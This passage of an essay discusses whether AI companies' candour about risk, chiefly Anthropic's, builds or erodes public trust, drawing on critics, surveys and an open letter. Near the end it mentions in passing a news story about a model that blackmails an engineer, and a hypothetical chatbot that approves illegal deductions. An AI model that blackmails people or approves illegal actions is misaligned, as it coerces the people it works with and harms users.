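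Her best example is a television advertisement in which Anthropic showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor and so is not a neutral judge, said he had thought it was satire. Still, viewers could plausibly remember the tombstones and forget which company paid for the advertisement.

However, the airline comparison is about advertising, and airlines can run cheerful advertisements partly because crash investigators inform the public about the dangers. AI has no such investigators, so if developers stopped discussing the risks of their own models, the public would lose much of its information about those risks.

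Amodei's warnings probably didn't cause much of the hostility either. American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject in November 2026, but according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are not the dangers Amodei is known for. People in India and Nigeria can also read his warnings, yet they trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do. The warnings may still have had some influence, since voters frightened by them may prefer to complain about water, and the warnings may get less attention in Nigeria.

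Researchers could test part of the question by showing some people a warning from an AI company and others a hopeful message, then asking both groups whether they trust the company. Neither Amodei nor Gioino cites such an experiment. Amodei also has an interest in believing that candour does him no harm.

The criticism continued into the autumn. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that the Republican senator accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

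Other critics think that the companies issue warnings because they profit from doing so. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists several versions of this theory. In one, companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. In another, they do it to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, the charge that Sacks later made against Amodei.

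Alexander considers all of these clearly false. He points out that academics with no ties to the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Their worry is good evidence that the warnings are more than a sales pitch, but a company could still repeat a true warning for selfish reasons. His other main argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in many cases before they worked in the industry, which is better evidence of their motives.

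Baker thinks the warnings harm the industry, whereas the cynics think they help it. Both could be right if the warnings impress investors and frighten everyone else. The range of theories also suggests that people can fit almost any statement about risk into what they already believe about a company. Someone convinced that Anthropic wants only money can treat a warning as advertising and a reassurance as a lie. A developer will probably need something other than another statement to change this person's mind.

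### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

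In their statement, the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cite its decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. Much of their case rests on information Anthropic itself had published. The company had written the original commitment, announced the change and explained its reasons at length, and its chief executive had publicly described the dangers of the technology it was building.

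Anthropic's openness therefore seems to have helped some well-informed people understand the company and oppose it, much as the nurse trusted the developer less after reading the minutes of the chatbot launch. Anthropic could not have broken a promise to pause if it had never made one, and critics would have found it harder to accuse the company of hypocrisy if it had never mentioned the danger. But if the critics are right about Anthropic, the disclosures did what they should by helping people judge it accurately.

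The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all have the same objection. Some may have disliked Anthropic before it published anything. The statement doesn't show what the wider public thought, because people who sign open letters are unusual and no available poll compares opinion before and after it. Few Americans had an opinion of Anthropic in the spring, so many may have first encountered the company through news about its share sale or its critics.

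### Reading the news instead of the document

Most people will never read a system card. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said the people who need such information are those who, like him, track the technology to prevent harm, and that they are "a minority in the world".

Reliable figures on how many people read AI developers' disclosures are hard to find, but people often skip documents that affect them much more directly. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy entirely, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students had to click past the terms to join, whereas people can use Claude without opening a system card.

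Short personal messages reach many more people than formal documents do. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic got 159 million views. Even if many of those came from people scrolling past, the post must have reached a far larger audience than any safety framework. If people form their opinions of AI companies from posts like this and from news stories, a developer's careful account of a decision will influence them mostly through other people's summaries.

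Those summaries can change what people believe about a company's motives even when accurate. In another of their experiments, Barcellos and Emett showed 300 Americans one of two articles about corporate profits, made to look like *New York Times* stories. One emphasised that most Americans own shares and benefit when companies do well, and the other that the richest 10% get most of the gains. Both claims are true, but people who read the second article were more cynical about the companies on average (3.83, compared with 3.50 for the first).

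That difference is much smaller than the one between the selfish and the generous executives. But it came from a single short article, and people who follow the news read many. Journalists also have a reason to emphasize the more alarming side, since a story about a model that blackmails an engineer will attract more readers than one about a company that tests its models thoroughly.

A developer can try to avoid this by writing its own short version, as Anthropic did when it simplified its model cards for non-specialists. But the company then chooses what to leave out, and a suspicious reader has good reason to prefer a journalist's choice. A summary by an independent reviewer might satisfy both the company and the reader, if people knew of the reviewer and trusted it.

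Suppose the tax company published a full account of its launch. A reporter with room for one sentence might write that the company knew its chatbot approved illegal deductions and released it anyway. That would be true, but readers wouldn't learn how often the fault appeared, what the head of product had said in reply, or that the company had published all of this itself.
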